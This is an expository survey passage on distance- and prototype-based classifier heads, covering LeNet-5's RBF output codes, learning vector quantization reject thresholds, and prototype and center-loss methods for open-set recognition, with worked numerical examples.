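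In *Gradient-Based Learning Applied to Document Recognition*, LeCun, Bottou and colleagues (1998) built a two-stage network as a baseline for the handwritten digits of MNIST. The first stage had 1,000 Gaussian kernels over the raw pixels, 100 for each digit, with centres chosen by k-means on that digit's training images. They computed the output weights with a regularised pseudo-inverse. The network's test error was 3.6%, compared with 12% for a linear classifier, 4.5% for an ordinary network with 1,000 hidden units, and 0.95% for LeNet-5. Kernels were competitive with other simple methods on pixels. LeNet-5's much lower error probably came from learning features, since even LeNet-1, a convolutional network with only about 2,600 parameters, reached 1.7%.

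Poggio and Girosi (1990), in *Networks for Approximation and Learning*, let the centres move during training too. For one output and Gaussian kernels, gradient descent on the squared error moves centre y_j in the direction

λ_j Σ_i e_i K_j(x_i) (x_i − y_j)

where e_i is the target minus the output for training input x_i. The centre moves toward inputs where a larger contribution from its kernel would reduce the error, and away from inputs where it would increase the error. It stops when the sum is zero. At that point the centre is a weighted average of the inputs, but some of the weights may be negative, so it can lie outside the data it came from.

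Moving the centres removes the guarantee of a global optimum. Broomhead and Lowe had already described a compromise in which nonlinear optimisation slowly moves the centres while linear algebra keeps the output weights optimal for the current centres.

### LeNet-5's character codes

LeNet-5 turns an image of 32 by 32 pixels into 84 features. Each feature is a scaled hyperbolic tangent, so it lies between −1.716 and 1.716. The output layer stores a code w_i of 84 numbers for each class i and computes its squared distance from the features x:

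y_i = Σ_j (x_j − w_ij)²

LeCun and colleagues treat y_i as a penalty, and the network chooses the class with the smallest penalty. Taking exp(−y_i) converts this penalty into a Gaussian kernel value with σ² = ½. They also interpret y_i as the negative log-likelihood of a Gaussian, up to a constant.

LeNet-5's designers chose the output codes by hand and kept them fixed, at least at first. Every number in a code is 1 or −1, and the numbers form a small stylised picture of the character on a grid 7 wide and 12 high, which is why the layer before the output has 84 features. Both values lie well inside the range of the scaled hyperbolic tangent that produces the features, which keeps the features away from the function's flat ends, where learning is slow.

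Each pixel in which two codes differ adds 4 to the squared distance between them. Capital O, small o and zero look alike, so their codes are close, and an ambiguous circle gets similar penalties for all three. A later stage that uses spelling can then choose among them. LeCun and colleagues concede that this is not particularly useful for isolated digits, but it helps with strings drawn from the full set of 95 printable characters.

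"Gradient-Based Learning Applied to Document Recognition" gives two further objections to using one output unit per class. First, with more than a few dozen classes, each unit must be off most of the time, which is hard to achieve with sigmoid units. Second, a recogniser that reads whole words must also reject stray marks and badly cut pieces of characters, and sigmoid units are less suited to this. A distance unit responds only within a well-circumscribed region, and unusual patterns are more likely to fall outside it. This second argument favours distance units whether or not the target codes are pictures of characters.

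The codes all have squared length 84, so LeNet-5 with these codes chooses the same class as a linear head with weights 2w_i, by the same cancellation as in the three-centroid example.

### Two losses and the collapse of learned codes

The simpler loss is the average penalty of the correct class. If D_p is the correct class of training image p and there are P images,

E = (1/P) Σ_p y_Dp

LeCun and colleagues consider this loss adequate for most cases when the codes are fixed. If training can also change the codes, the loss has a trivial solution in which all the codes are identical and the features equal that shared code for every image. Every penalty is then 0, so the loss is minimal, but the output no longer depends on the input.

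A network can drift toward this solution even while it classifies every training image correctly. Suppose the features of each class still vary a little around that class's code. Halving all the features and codes then divides the loss by four without changing any classification. The loss does not include the wrong classes, so nothing in it opposes the shrinkage.

The second loss adds a competitive term:

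E = (1/P) Σ_p [ y_Dp + log(e^−j + Σ_i e^−y_i) ]

where j is a positive constant. The expression in brackets is the negative logarithm of

p_D = e^−y_D / (e^−j + Σ_i e^−y_i)

which is a softmax probability with one extra class. LeCun and colleagues call this a background "rubbish" class. Its penalty is always j, so it becomes the most probable class when the features are far from every code. It plays a similar part to the wide background density of Meinke and Hein, though here the distances are between features and codes instead of between images.

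The table shows the effect for two classes and j = 4. In the second row, both penalties are 10 higher, as if the features had moved away from both codes.

| Penalty: correct, wrong | Probability: correct | Wrong | Rubbish | Correct, without the constant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 3 | 0.67 | 0.24 | 0.09 | 0.73 |
| 12, 13 | 0.0003 | 0.0001 | 0.9995 | 0.73 |

Without e^−j, the two rows are indistinguishable. The constant also changes training in the second row. The gradient raises a wrong class's penalty with a strength equal to that class's probability, and lowers the correct class's penalty with a strength of 1 − p_D. Without the constant, both strengths are 0.27. With it, they are 0.0001 and 0.9997, so training pulls the features toward the correct code at almost full strength even though the correct class is already ahead. LeCun and colleagues describe the weaker push on wrong classes,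 saying that the constant stops training from raising penalties that are already very large. The stronger pull toward the correct code matters for rejection, because a distance threshold works only if familiar inputs end up close to their codes.

The competitive term also gives a collapsed network a high loss. With ten classes and j = 4, the loss at collapse is log(10.018), or 2.30, compared with log(1.018), or 0.02, when the features sit exactly on well-separated codes. The gradient is still zero at exact collapse, because a squared distance has zero slope where it equals zero. But exact collapse is no longer a minimum, since moving each class's code and features slightly away from those of the other classes lowers the loss.

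Fixed codes prevent complete collapse under the plain loss, because the same features cannot match several different codes. LeCun and colleagues warn that a milder collapse can still occur when the features become constant. If two equally common classes have codes that differ in 20 pixels, features halfway between them give a penalty of 20 for both. Such constant outputs form a saddle point that attracts gradient descent from almost every direction and is very difficult to leave. The paper also mentions a different collapse when the kernel widths can adapt, since dividing each squared distance by a width that can grow without limit would send every penalty to 0.

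The same paper describes a handwriting recogniser for pen computers, with 95 output units, that did learn its codes. Training began on isolated characters, with fixed codes and the plain loss. It then adjusted all the weights and codes together, using a version of the competitive loss for whole words. This second stage reduced word errors from 4.6% to 3.2% in the version that first cuts words into candidate characters, with a dictionary of 25,461 words. The result shows that the codes could be learned without collapse, but it does not measure the benefit of learning them, because all the other weights changed at the same time.

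### What the early systems rejected

LeCun and colleagues decided whether to reject a single digit using the difference between the scores of the best two classes. They report the share of MNIST test images that each of several classifiers had to reject to reduce the error to 0.5%.

| Classifier | Error without rejection | Share rejected for 0.5% error |
|---|---|---|
| Nearest neighbours on straightened images | 2.4% | 8.1% |
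| LeNet-1 | 1.7% | 3.7% |
| LeNet-4 | 1.1% | 1.8% |
| LeNet-4 with a nearest-neighbour last layer | 1.1% | 1.6% |
| LeNet-4 with a local linear last layer | 1.1% | 1.4% |
| Three LeNet-4 networks combined | 0.7% | 0.5% |

The comparison leaves out LeNet-5. Its closest test of a distance-based output is a version of LeNet-4 with the last layer replaced by a nearest-neighbour classifier. This version made as many errors as the original but needed slightly fewer rejections, 160 instead of 180 among the 10,000 test images. A classifier with no fixed reference points improved more. All the test images were digits, so the figures measure how well the networks handled ambiguous inputs, not unfamiliar ones. The rejection rule could not have detected unfamiliar inputs from LeNet-5's distances either, because the difference between two penalties is linear in the features and can be large however far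 the features are from both codes.

LeNet-5 had to handle non-characters in a commercial system for reading the amounts on bank cheques. LeCun and colleagues gave it a rubbish class in addition to the 95 character classes and trained it on pieces of ink that the system had cut out wrongly. On 646 machine-printed business cheques, the system read 82% correctly, misread 1% and rejected 17%. The previous system had read 68% correctly, misread 1% and rejected 31%.

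That improvement is weak evidence for distance outputs. The system rejected whole cheques based on the estimated probability of its best reading relative to all other readings, because raw penalties were not comparable between cheques. LeCun and colleagues attribute the gain to a larger network with more training data, better use of the grammar of amounts, and a design that was easier to adjust. They also claim that distance units are better than sigmoid units at rejecting non-characters, but they report no such comparison.

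LeCun and his colleagues avoided converting each character's penalties into probabilities early on because forcing the class probabilities to sum to 1 could destroy the information needed to reject every class, for instance when a piece of ink is not a character at all. They thought an explicit "garbage class" would only partly solve this, because training it properly would require a model of examples that nobody has seen or labelled.

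### The step to softmax

The 1998 paper describes three difficulties with distance outputs: learned codes can collapse, a saddle point remains when the codes are fixed, and training needs a competitive loss. It does not present these as reasons to prefer softmax, which it lists among commonly used network modules. The explanation that researchers gave up distance outputs because they were hard to train comes from later authors, including van Amersfoort and colleagues in 2020. Saturating gradients are one of the difficulties with later kernel heads.

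Later networks may also have replaced the RBF layer with a softmax head because the two are closely related. With codes of equal length and no constant e^−j, LeNet-5's competitive loss is exactly the usual softmax loss for a linear head with weights 2w_i. Learning those weights freely gives the standard softmax head, with no need to draw the codes or choose j. The change discards the distance to the codes, but testing only on known classes would not reveal this drawback. This relationship would explain why the change was easy to make, but it is not evidence of what the designers of later networks had in mind.

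## Learning vector quantization and its reject thresholds

While softmax heads became dominant in deep networks, a smaller group of researchers kept using learning vector quantization (LVQ). *Prototype-based Neural Network Layers* (Saralajew, Rees and colleagues, 2018) dates the method to work by Teuvo Kohonen in 1988. An LVQ classifier has a fixed number of prototypes, each with a class label, and gives an input the label of the nearest one. Fischer and colleagues later worked out how to choose the best reject thresholds for such classifiers, but tuned and tested the thresholds only on inputs from known classes.

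### Attracting and repelling prototypes

Kohonen's basic rule takes one training input x at a time and finds the nearest prototype w. If their labels match, the prototype moves a small fraction η of the way toward the input. If they differ, it moves the same amount away:

w ← w + η(x − w) if the label is right

w ← w − η(x − w) if the label is wrong

With η = 0.1, an input at 3 moves a prototype at 1 to 1.2 if the labels match and to 0.8 if they differ.

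A later version, LVQ2.1, moves two prototypes at once. It attracts the nearest prototype with the input's label and repels the nearest one with a different label, but only for inputs close to the midplane between the two. Sato and Yamada (1995) showed in *Generalized Learning Vector Quantization* that this rule drives prototypes apart. Suppose the correct prototype is at +1, the wrong one is at −1 and the input is at 0.2. Each step is η times the distance to the input, so the correct prototype moves 0.8η toward the input and the wrong one moves 1.2η away from it. Both move left, so the gap grows by 0.4η. Most inputs are closer to the correct prototype, so most updates widen the gap.

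Prototypes can drift away from the training data and still classify it well. Prototypes at −10 and +10 put the boundary at 0, just as prototypes at −1 and +1 do. But if the training inputs lie around −1 and +1, they are far from the prototypes at −10 and +10, and a threshold on distance would reject them.

Sato and Yamada's generalized LVQ (GLVQ) prevents the drift by deriving the updates from a cost function. Let d₁ be the squared distance from x to the nearest prototype with the same label, and d₂ the squared distance to the nearest prototype with a different label. Then

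μ(x) = (d₁ − d₂) / (d₁ + d₂)

lies between −1 and 1 and is negative when the classifier is right. The cost is the sum of f(μ) over the training inputs, where f is an increasing function. Gradient descent on this cost, with step size α, gives

w₁ ← w₁ + α f′(μ) · d₂/(d₁ + d₂)² · (x − w₁)

w₂ ← w₂ − α f′(μ) · d₁/(d₁ + d₂)² · (x − w₂)

The squared distance to the other prototype now scales each step. In the example, the attraction is proportional to 1.44 × 0.8 = 1.15 and the repulsion to 0.64 × 1.2 = 0.77, so the gap shrinks.

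Sato and Yamada chose f to be a sigmoid that grows steeper during training, which gradually concentrates learning on inputs near the boundary. They tested the method on printed Chinese characters, with 500 classes, one prototype per class and 6,500 test images. Using the class averages as prototypes gave an error of 0.23%, LVQ2.1 gave 0.11% and GLVQ gave 0.05%. Rejecting every character with μ of −0.02 or more would have removed all of GLVQ's remaining errors at a rejection rate of 0.08%, or about five rejections to catch about three errors. They describe no separate data for choosing this threshold, so the result is better read as an illustration than as a test.

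### Learned metrics and robust soft LVQ

Plain squared distance gives every feature the same weight, even one that is mostly noise. Generalized matrix LVQ (GMLVQ) replaces it with

d_Λ(w, x) = (x − w)ᵀ Λ (x − w)

and learns the matrix Λ together with the prototypes, using the same cost. Λ must be positive semidefinite, which keeps the distance from becoming negative.

Suppose the prototypes are at (0, 0) and (2, 0), the second feature is noise, and an input of the first class is at (0.5, 3). Its plain squared distances are 9.25 and 11.25, so μ is only −0.10. If Λ has 1 and 0.01 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, the distances become 0.34 and 2.34, and μ falls to −0.75. But an unusual value of the second feature now has little effect, and with a weight of 0, no value of that feature could lead to a rejection. This resembles feature collapse in a deep network.

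A local version, LGMLVQ, learns a separate matrix for each prototype, much as DUQ learns a matrix W_c for each class. A neural network can also replace the matrix. Saralajew and colleagues trained a 50-layer ResNet with a prototype output layer on Tiny ImageNet, a set of small photographs in 200 classes, and reached 67.4% validation accuracy. They also tried rejecting inputs outside a ball around each prototype, and training with separate penalties for errors and rejections, but they give no rejection figures for either. Other researchers have learned prototypes inside convolutional networks for open-set recognition or trained deep GLVQ networks under a Lipschitz bound.

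Robust soft LVQ (RSLVQ) treats each prototype as the centre of a Gaussian. If all the Gaussians have the same width and prior weight, the estimated probability of class y is

P(y | x) = Σ_{j with label y} exp(−d_j/2σ²) / Σ_j exp(−d_j/2σ²)

where d_j is the squared distance to prototype j. Training maximises the logarithm of this probability for the correct labels, which is equivalent to minimising the usual cross-entropy loss. With one prototype per class, the formula is the softmax over negative squared distances that Snell and colleagues used, so its confidence tends to 1 far from the prototypes.

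The Gaussians also define a density over the inputs, which falls to 0 far from the prototypes, but RSLVQ does not train that density to match the data. For example, prototypes at −2 and +2 with σ² = 2 give the same class probabilities, and therefore the same training loss, as prototypes at −1 and +1 with σ² = 1, though their densities differ.

### Two certainty measures

Fischer and colleagues reject an input when a certainty measure r(x) is below a threshold. For RSLVQ, they use the highest estimated class probability. For GMLVQ and LGMLVQ, they use the relative similarity

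r(x) = (d⁻ − d⁺) / (d⁻ + d⁺)

where d⁺ is the distance to the nearest prototype, as the classifier measures it, and d⁻ is the distance to the nearest prototype of any other class. It ranges from 0, for a tie, to 1, at a prototype. For a correctly classified training input it equals −μ, so training that lowers the GLVQ cost also raises this certainty.

The table compares the two measures for prototypes of different classes at −1 and +1, using squared distances. It also includes the highest kernel value, with σ = 1.

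| Input | d⁺ and d⁻ | Relative similarity | Estimated class probability | Highest kernel value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.64 and 1.44 | 0.38 | 0.60 | 0.73 |
| 3 | 4 and 16 | 0.60 | 0.998 | 0.14 |
| 10 | 81 and 121 | 0.20 | 0.999999998 | 2.6 × 10⁻¹⁸ |

The estimated class probability detects only the ambiguous input at 0.2, while relative similarity is low for both that input and the distant one at 10. *Explaining Reject Options of Learning Vector Quantization Classifiers* (Artelt, Brinkrolf and colleagues, 2022) notes that relative similarity approaches 0 both at the decision boundary and far from the prototypes. For a positive input x in this example, it simplifies to 2x/(x² + 1), which is the same for x and 1/x. An input at 0.1, which is almost a tie between the classes, therefore has the same relative similarity as the one at 10, so the value doesn't show whether the classifier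 rejected an input because it was ambiguous or because it was far from the prototypes.

The same symmetry links the two limits of the accepted region. A threshold of 0.5 accepts positive inputs from 0.27 to 3.73, and a threshold of 0.1 accepts positive inputs from 0.05 to 19.95. Sato and Yamada's threshold of 0.02 would accept everything from 0.01 to about 100. In more dimensions the region is a ball, so any positive threshold rejects inputs far enough away. Fischer and colleagues conclude that the measure correctly identifies outliers, but lowering the threshold to accept more inputs near the boundary also accepts inputs much farther from the prototypes.

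Artelt and colleagues also consider the distance to the decision boundary as a certainty measure. In this example, that distance keeps growing with x, so the input at 10 would have the highest certainty of the three.

### One threshold or one per prototype

A relative similarity that is normal for one class can be suspiciously low for another. Fischer and colleagues built an artificial dataset, the pearl necklace, to show this. It has five Gaussian clusters with very different spreads, arranged in a row. One is centred at 44 with a standard deviation of 20, the next at 85 with a standard deviation of 0.5, and the one after that at 100.

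Suppose each cluster has a prototype at its centre. A point at 64, one standard deviation to the right of the wide cluster's centre, has squared distances of 400 and 441 and a relative similarity of 0.05. A point at 85.5, one standard deviation from the narrow cluster's centre, has squared distances of 0.25 and 210.25 and a relative similarity of 0.998. A threshold high enough to be useful in the narrow cluster would reject most of the wide one.

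A local reject option sets a separate threshold for each prototype's Voronoi cell, the region of inputs closer to that prototype than to any other. With one prototype per class, there is one threshold per class. Local thresholds could in principle also help reject unfamiliar inputs. An input at 90 is ten standard deviations from the centre of the narrow cluster, but its relative similarity is 0.60. A local threshold of 0.97 would reject it, whereas a global threshold low enough to accept the point at 64 would also accept this one.

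### Finding the best thresholds

Fischer and colleagues call a rejected input a true reject if the classifier had mislabeled it and a false reject if the classifier had labeled it correctly. They look for thresholds that give the most true rejects for each number of false rejects.

With a single threshold, this only requires sorting the inputs by certainty. In the earlier example of ten ranked inputs, where the first, second and fourth were errors, rejecting only one or three inputs is never worthwhile, because the next input is an error that a slightly higher threshold would reject without an additional false reject. The useful thresholds are therefore the certainty values of correctly classified inputs, plus one that rejects everything if the most certain input is an error.

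With local thresholds, the same sorting works inside each cell, but the false rejects then have to be divided among the cells. Fischer and colleagues illustrate this with three cells. The table shows how many errors are caught in each cell for a given number of false rejects there.

| False rejects in the cell | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cell 1 | 3 | 4 | 6 | 9 |
| Cell 2 | 2 | 3 | 6 | – |
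| Cell 3 | 1 | 2 | 10 | 20 |

Thresholds that allow one false reject in each cell catch 4 + 3 + 2 = 9 errors. Thresholds that allow three false rejects in cell 3 and none elsewhere catch 3 + 2 + 20 = 25. Each threshold in the first set is among the best for its own cell, but together they catch 16 fewer errors than the second set for the same total of three false rejects.

Trying all combinations is easy with three cells, but their number grows exponentially with the number of prototypes. Dynamic programming avoids this by adding one cell at a time. If E_j(i) is the number of errors caught in cell j with i false rejects, the most errors that the first j cells can catch with n false rejects is

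B_j(n) = max over i of [B_{j−1}(n − i) + E_j(i)]

In the example, cells 1 and 2 together can catch 5, 6, 9 or 11 errors with 0, 1, 2 or 3 false rejects. With three false rejects in total, adding cell 3 gives four options: 11 + 1, 9 + 2, 6 + 10 and 5 + 20 errors. The last option catches the most, 25. The method always finds the optimum, but its running time grows with the square of the number of data points.

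Fischer and colleagues also propose a faster greedy method. It starts with the thresholds that cause no false rejects and repeatedly raises the one that catches the most additional errors. At each step it also checks whether putting all the false rejects into a single cell would be better, and it looks further ahead when several cells tie. In the example, one false reject would catch one more error in any of the three cells, so the method looks two false rejects ahead, chooses cell 3 and catches 15 errors. With three false rejects it reaches the optimal 25. With six it catches 30 errors rather than the optimal 31, because it has already assigned two false rejects to cell 2 and does not move them to cell 1, where they would catch more.

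Apart from the initial sorting, the greedy method's running time is linear in the number of data points. On the training data, its accuracy-reject curves were almost identical to the optimal ones. Dynamic programming was visibly better only on two small datasets, mainly where the classifier rejected a large share of the inputs. Fischer and colleagues used the greedy method for their other experiments.

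### Where local thresholds stopped helping

These experiments used one prototype per class, set the thresholds on training data and measured accuracy on held-out data. The table compares local and global thresholds.

| Dataset | Contents | Effect of local thresholds |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian clusters | Two overlapping artificial classes | Almost none for any classifier |
| Pearl necklace | Five artificial clusters with different spreads | Large gain for RSLVQ and GMLVQ, none needed for LGMLVQ |
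| Image segmentation | 2,310 patches of outdoor images, 7 classes | Clear gain for RSLVQ and GMLVQ |
| Tecator | 215 spectra of meat, high or low in fat | Slight gain for GMLVQ |
| Coil | 1,440 images of 20 rotated objects | Clear gain for RSLVQ |
| Adrenal tumours | Steroid measurements from 147 patients, benign or malignant | For GMLVQ, almost none up to 10% rejected, a gain beyond that |

Local thresholds helped the simpler classifiers most. RSLVQ uses one σ for all prototypes and GMLVQ uses one matrix, so neither can adjust to clusters with different spreads. LGMLVQ can, because it has a matrix for each prototype. On the pearl necklace data, it matched the best possible rejection rule with either a global threshold or local ones. The gain also depends on the data, since RSLVQ and GMLVQ did not need local thresholds for the two Gaussian clusters.

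Rejecting inputs raised accuracy on several datasets. LGMLVQ classified 95% of the image patches correctly, and rejecting 10% of all patches raised its accuracy by 3 percentage points. On Coil, it reached 100% after rejecting fewer than 2% of the images, while GMLVQ reached 100% only after rejecting almost 10%. On the tumour data, GMLVQ's accuracy-reject curve was comparable to that of a support vector machine, although GMLVQ stored two prototypes and the support vector machine stored an average of 31 training points.

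The data contain only known classes, so the thresholds are not chosen to reject inputs from unknown classes. For the same reason, the advantage of local thresholds remains untested for the unfamiliar input at 90.

### Explaining a rejection

Because relative similarity does not reveal why an input was rejected, a user may want an explanation. Artelt and colleagues provide one in the form of a counterfactual, a changed version of the input that the classifier would accept. For a rejected input x, they look for the x′ that minimises

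Σ_i |x_i − x′_i| subject to r(x′) ≥ θ

Summing the absolute changes favours solutions that alter only a few features. For relative similarity, the search splits into one convex problem per prototype. A standard solver can handle each problem quickly, and the method keeps the solution with the smallest total change.

In the example with prototypes at −1 and +1, a threshold of 0.5 rejects the inputs 0.1 and 10, which have the same relative similarity. The counterfactual for 0.1 is 0.27, which is farther from the decision boundary, and the counterfactual for 10 is 3.73, which is much closer to the prototypes. So the direction of the change distinguishes the ambiguous input, 0.1, from the unfamiliar one, 10.

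To test whether the explanations identify the right features, Artelt and colleagues added noise to a random 30% of the features. For each input that the classifier rejected only because of the noise, they counted how many of the noisy features the explanation included. They used four datasets, three of them medical. The table gives the results for breast cancer data with 30 features. The first column of numbers comes from a separate experiment on rejected inputs without added noise.

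| Explanation | Mean number of features changed | Share of noisy features included |
|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual for relative similarity | 12.7 | 0.99 |
| Counterfactual for distance to the boundary | 4.2 | 0.45 |
| Counterfactual for estimated class probability | 26.0 | 1.00 |
| Nearest accepted training example, by relative similarity | 30.0 | 1.00 |

An explanation that changes every feature includes all the noisy ones, so the last column means little without the one before it. Relative similarity gives the best combination here, since its explanations include nearly all the noisy features but change fewer than half of all features. The explanations for distance to the boundary are the shortest, but they miss more than half of the noisy features. Artelt and colleagues did not test the explanations on people and say that a user study is needed.

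### A prototype network with shared components

Saralajew, Rana and colleagues (2024), in *A Robust Prototype-Based Network with Interpretable RBF Classifier Foundations*, connect LVQ with radial basis function networks. Their classifier uses components, which are learned points like prototypes but without class labels. The kernel value K_k(x) is the probability that component k is present in the input. A class can count either the presence or the absence of a component as evidence:

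p_c(x) = Σ_k b_ck [ r_ck K_k(x) + (1 − r_ck)(1 − K_k(x)) ]

Here b_ck is the weight of component k for class c, and the weights for each class sum to 1. The number r_ck ranges from 0, if the class requires the component to be absent, to 1, if the class requires it to be present. The formula is a radial basis function network with a constant term for each class. If every class requires just one component of its own to be present, the constant terms vanish and the network classifies inputs by their nearest prototype, as GLVQ does.

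Saralajew and colleagues argue that a radial basis function architecture explains why prototype networks detect unfamiliar inputs well. They cite Hein and colleagues' theorem on low confidence far from the centres, van Amersfoort and colleagues' DUQ results, and published results for several other prototype networks. They acknowledge that one of those networks, PIPNet, detects unfamiliar inputs very well without a radial basis function, so the architecture cannot be the whole explanation.

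The argument does not fully apply to their own network either. For an input far from all the components, every kernel value is 0 and the output for class c becomes Σ_k b_ck(1 − r_ck), the total weight that the class gives to absent components. Suppose class A requires a single component to be present and class B requires the same component to be absent. Every input far from that component then gets an output of 0 for A and 1 for B, however unfamiliar it is. Counting absence as evidence adds the constant terms that the theorem of Hein and colleagues excludes.

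The experiments cover accuracy, interpretability and robustness to adversarial changes, but not rejection. On MNIST's handwritten digits, using pixels directly as input, the new network was 87.4% accurate with 20 components, compared with 80.5% for GLVQ with 20 prototypes and 92.2% for an unconstrained radial basis function network. When an attacker could move each image by a Euclidean distance of up to 1, accuracy fell to 68.1% for the new network and 59.6% for GLVQ. Robustness to small changes in familiar images does not ensure that a classifier will reject unfamiliar ones.

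A deep version classified 87.8% of the images correctly on CUB, a set of photographs of 200 bird species, compared with 84.3% for PIPNet. Without evidence from absent components, its accuracy fell to 28.6%, so this evidence, which can raise the output for distant inputs, also seems essential to its accuracy. But the deep version compares features with components through dot products and a softmax, as PIPNet does, instead of kernels, so its results are not evidence about a kernel head. Saralajew and colleagues report that they could not reliably train the kernels on top of a deep feature extractor. When each component had its own trainable kernel width, some widths became so small that their components stopped learning before reaching useful positions.

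## Class centres learned inside deep networks for open-set recognition

Saralajew and colleagues could not reliably train Gaussian kernels on top of a deep feature extractor. Several methods for open-set recognition avoid this difficulty by leaving out the kernel and directly using the distances to a point kept for each class. Between 2016 and 2021, their published AUROCs rose far above those of softmax networks. Vaze, Han and colleagues (2021), in *Open-Set Recognition*, showed that most of this lead disappears when the softmax network is trained equally well.

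These methods are meant to reduce what Scheirer and colleagues, who formalised the task in 2013, called open space risk, the share of the accepted region that lies far from the training data of the known classes. A softmax head with no reject option accepts the whole feature space, so nearly all of its accepted region is open space. Limiting the distance to the class points shrinks the accepted region to a set of balls. This helps only if familiar inputs land inside the balls and unfamiliar ones outside, which depends on training.

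### OpenMax: distances after ordinary training

Bendale and Boult (2016), in *Towards Open Set Deep Networks*, added distances to a network already trained with an ordinary softmax. Their method, OpenMax, uses the vector of class scores v computed just before the softmax. For each class, it averages the score vectors of the training inputs that the network classified correctly. It then measures the distance d from each of these vectors to the average and fits a Weibull distribution, a standard model for extreme values, to the largest distances. The fitted function F_i(d) is near 0 at distances typical of class i and near 1 at distances that few of its training inputs reach.

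For a new input at distance d_i from the average of class i, OpenMax moves part of that class's score to an extra "unknown" class:

v_i′ = v_i (1 − a_i F_i(d_i))

v_unknown = Σ_i v_i a_i F_i(d_i)

The factor a_i is 1 for the highest-scoring class, smaller for the next few and 0 for the rest. Softmax then converts all the scores, including the new one, into probabilities. OpenMax rejects the input if "unknown" is the most probable class or if the highest probability is below a threshold. The rule therefore uses both absolute distance, through F_i, and relative class scores, through the softmax.

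For example, an input might have scores of 8, 3 and 1, with only the top class adjusted. If F is 0.1, the top class keeps 7.2 of its 8 points and has a probability of 0.98. If F is 0.9, 7.2 points go to "unknown" instead, which then has a probability of 0.98.

Bendale and Boult tested OpenMax on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, together with thousands of unfamiliar and deliberately misleading images. They report that it clearly outperformed a threshold on softmax probabilities. On the smaller benchmark that later papers use, OpenMax performs about as well as softmax, with an AUROC between 0.009 lower and 0.018 higher, depending on the dataset.

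Miller, Sünderhauf and colleagues (2020) offer an explanation in *Class Anchor Clustering*. OpenMax assumes that each class forms a tight cluster of score vectors, but ordinary training does not ensure this, because different score vectors can give the same softmax output. For example, the vectors (5, 0, 0) and (105, 100, 100) have the same training loss although they are 173 units apart. One remedy is to stop using distances to class averages. Lyu, Gutierrez and Beksi (2023) do this in *MetaMax* by modelling the class scores directly, and they report better results than OpenMax. The other remedy is to change the training so that each class does form a tight cluster.

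### Center loss, and why a pull alone collapses

Wen, Zhang and colleagues (2016), in *A Discriminative Feature Learning Approach for Deep Face Recognition*, wanted features that would also work for people who were not in the training set. They kept the softmax head and added a term, the center loss, that pulls the features z_i of each image toward the centroid c of its class:

L = L_softmax + (λ/2) Σ_i ‖z_i − c_{y_i}‖²

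Here y_i is the class of image i. The features change at every training step, so computing exact centroids would require a pass through the whole training set each time. The method instead corrects the centroids from each small batch:

c_j ← c_j + α Σ_{i in class j} (z_i − c_j) / (1 + n_j)

where n_j is the number of images of class j in the batch and α is between 0 and 1. With α = 0.5, a centroid at 0 and three images with features 2, 4 and 6, the sum is 12, the divisor is 4, and the centroid moves to 1.5. The small step limits the effect of a few mislabelled images. DUQ's centroids also follow the features through a running average.

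Without the softmax term, the loss has the same trivial solution as LeNet-5's plain loss with learned codes. Here gradient descent moves only the features and the centroids follow, but a collapse still occurs, even from well-separated classes. To see this, multiply every feature vector by a number s while the centroids stay at the class averages. At s = 1, the slope of the pull with respect to s is

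Σ_i z_i · (z_i − c_{y_i}) = Σ_i ‖z_i − c_{y_i}‖²

The two sides are equal because the deviations from a class average sum to zero within the class. The right side is positive as long as any class has some spread, so shrinking all the features lowers the loss. The centroids then move inward with the features, and the same argument applies again.

For example, let class A have features −3 and −1, and class B have features 1 and 3, with centroids at −2 and 2. The pull is ½(1 + 1 + 1 + 1) = 2. Multiplying the features by 0.9 lowers it to 1.70, and moving the centroids to the new averages, −1.8 and 1.8, lowers it to 1.62. The pull would be zero if each class shrank to its own point, but it would also be zero if both classes shrank to the same point, so it does not favour keeping them separate.

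Wen and colleagues report that training with the pull alone shrinks the features and centroids to zero. Salehi and colleagues describe a similar failure in Deep SVDD, a method for data with only one class, which pulls every training input toward one centre. After many passes through the data, it maps every input to that centre, whether or not the input is normal. The softmax term in center loss prevents this collapse, much as the competitive term did for LeNet-5.

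The combined loss worked well for faces. Wen and colleagues trained a network on about 700,000 images of 17,189 people, then tested whether it could tell if two photographs of people outside the training set showed the same person. Accuracy on 6,000 such pairs was 97.37% with softmax loss alone and 99.28% with center loss added. The test compares pairs of feature vectors and does not use the centroids, so center loss does not itself provide a rule for rejecting inputs.

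### Prototypes in place of the linear head

A network trained with center loss still classifies with a linear head, whose weights are separate from the centroids. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *Robust Classification with Convolutional Prototype Learning*, removed that head. Each class has one or more prototypes m, which training moves together with the feature extractor, and an input gets the label of the nearest one. With one prototype per class, the estimated probability of class y is

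p(y | x) = exp(−γ‖z − m_y‖²) / Σ_k exp(−γ‖z − m_k‖²)

where γ is a constant. Training minimises −log p(y | x) plus a compactness term that they call the prototype loss:

L = −log p(y | x) + λ‖z − m_y‖²

They also tried other classification losses, including one that adds a margin to the GLVQ ratio.

The compactness term is necessary because a softmax over squared distances is a linear classifier, so its loss keeps falling as features move deeper into the correct side of the boundary, even far beyond their prototype. For example, with two prototypes fixed at −1 and +1 and γ set to 1, an input of the second class with feature z has a classification loss of log(1 + exp(−4z)), which decreases as z grows and has no minimum. Adding the compactness term gives the total loss a minimum, at z = 1.92 when λ = 0.001 and at z = 1.18 when λ = 0.1. A distance threshold therefore needs a λ large enough to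 keep familiar inputs close to their prototypes.

The features became visibly more compact as λ increased, and classification accuracy did not fall. On CIFAR-10, a 32-layer residual network reached 92.63%, compared with 92.50% for a softmax head. Using up to five prototypes per class gave no improvement over one. Yang and colleagues suggest that the feature extractor is flexible enough to turn even a complicated class into a single cluster.

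To test rejection, they trained networks on MNIST digits and then showed the networks photographs from CIFAR-10. They tried two rules: a threshold on the class probability, which depends only on relative distances, and a threshold on the absolute distance to the nearest prototype. The table compares both rules with softmax at settings that accept about the same share of digits.

| Network and certainty score | Digits accepted | Photographs rejected |
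|---|---|---|
| Softmax head, largest probability | 99.1% | 25.2% |
| Prototypes, largest probability | 99.2% | 96.3% |
| Prototypes, distance to the nearest one | 99.2% | 99.99% |

Most of the improvement appears in the second row, where the score is still a probability, so it must come more from how training arranged the features than from the absolute distances. The test is easy because photographs look nothing like handwritten digits, and it covers only one pair of datasets.

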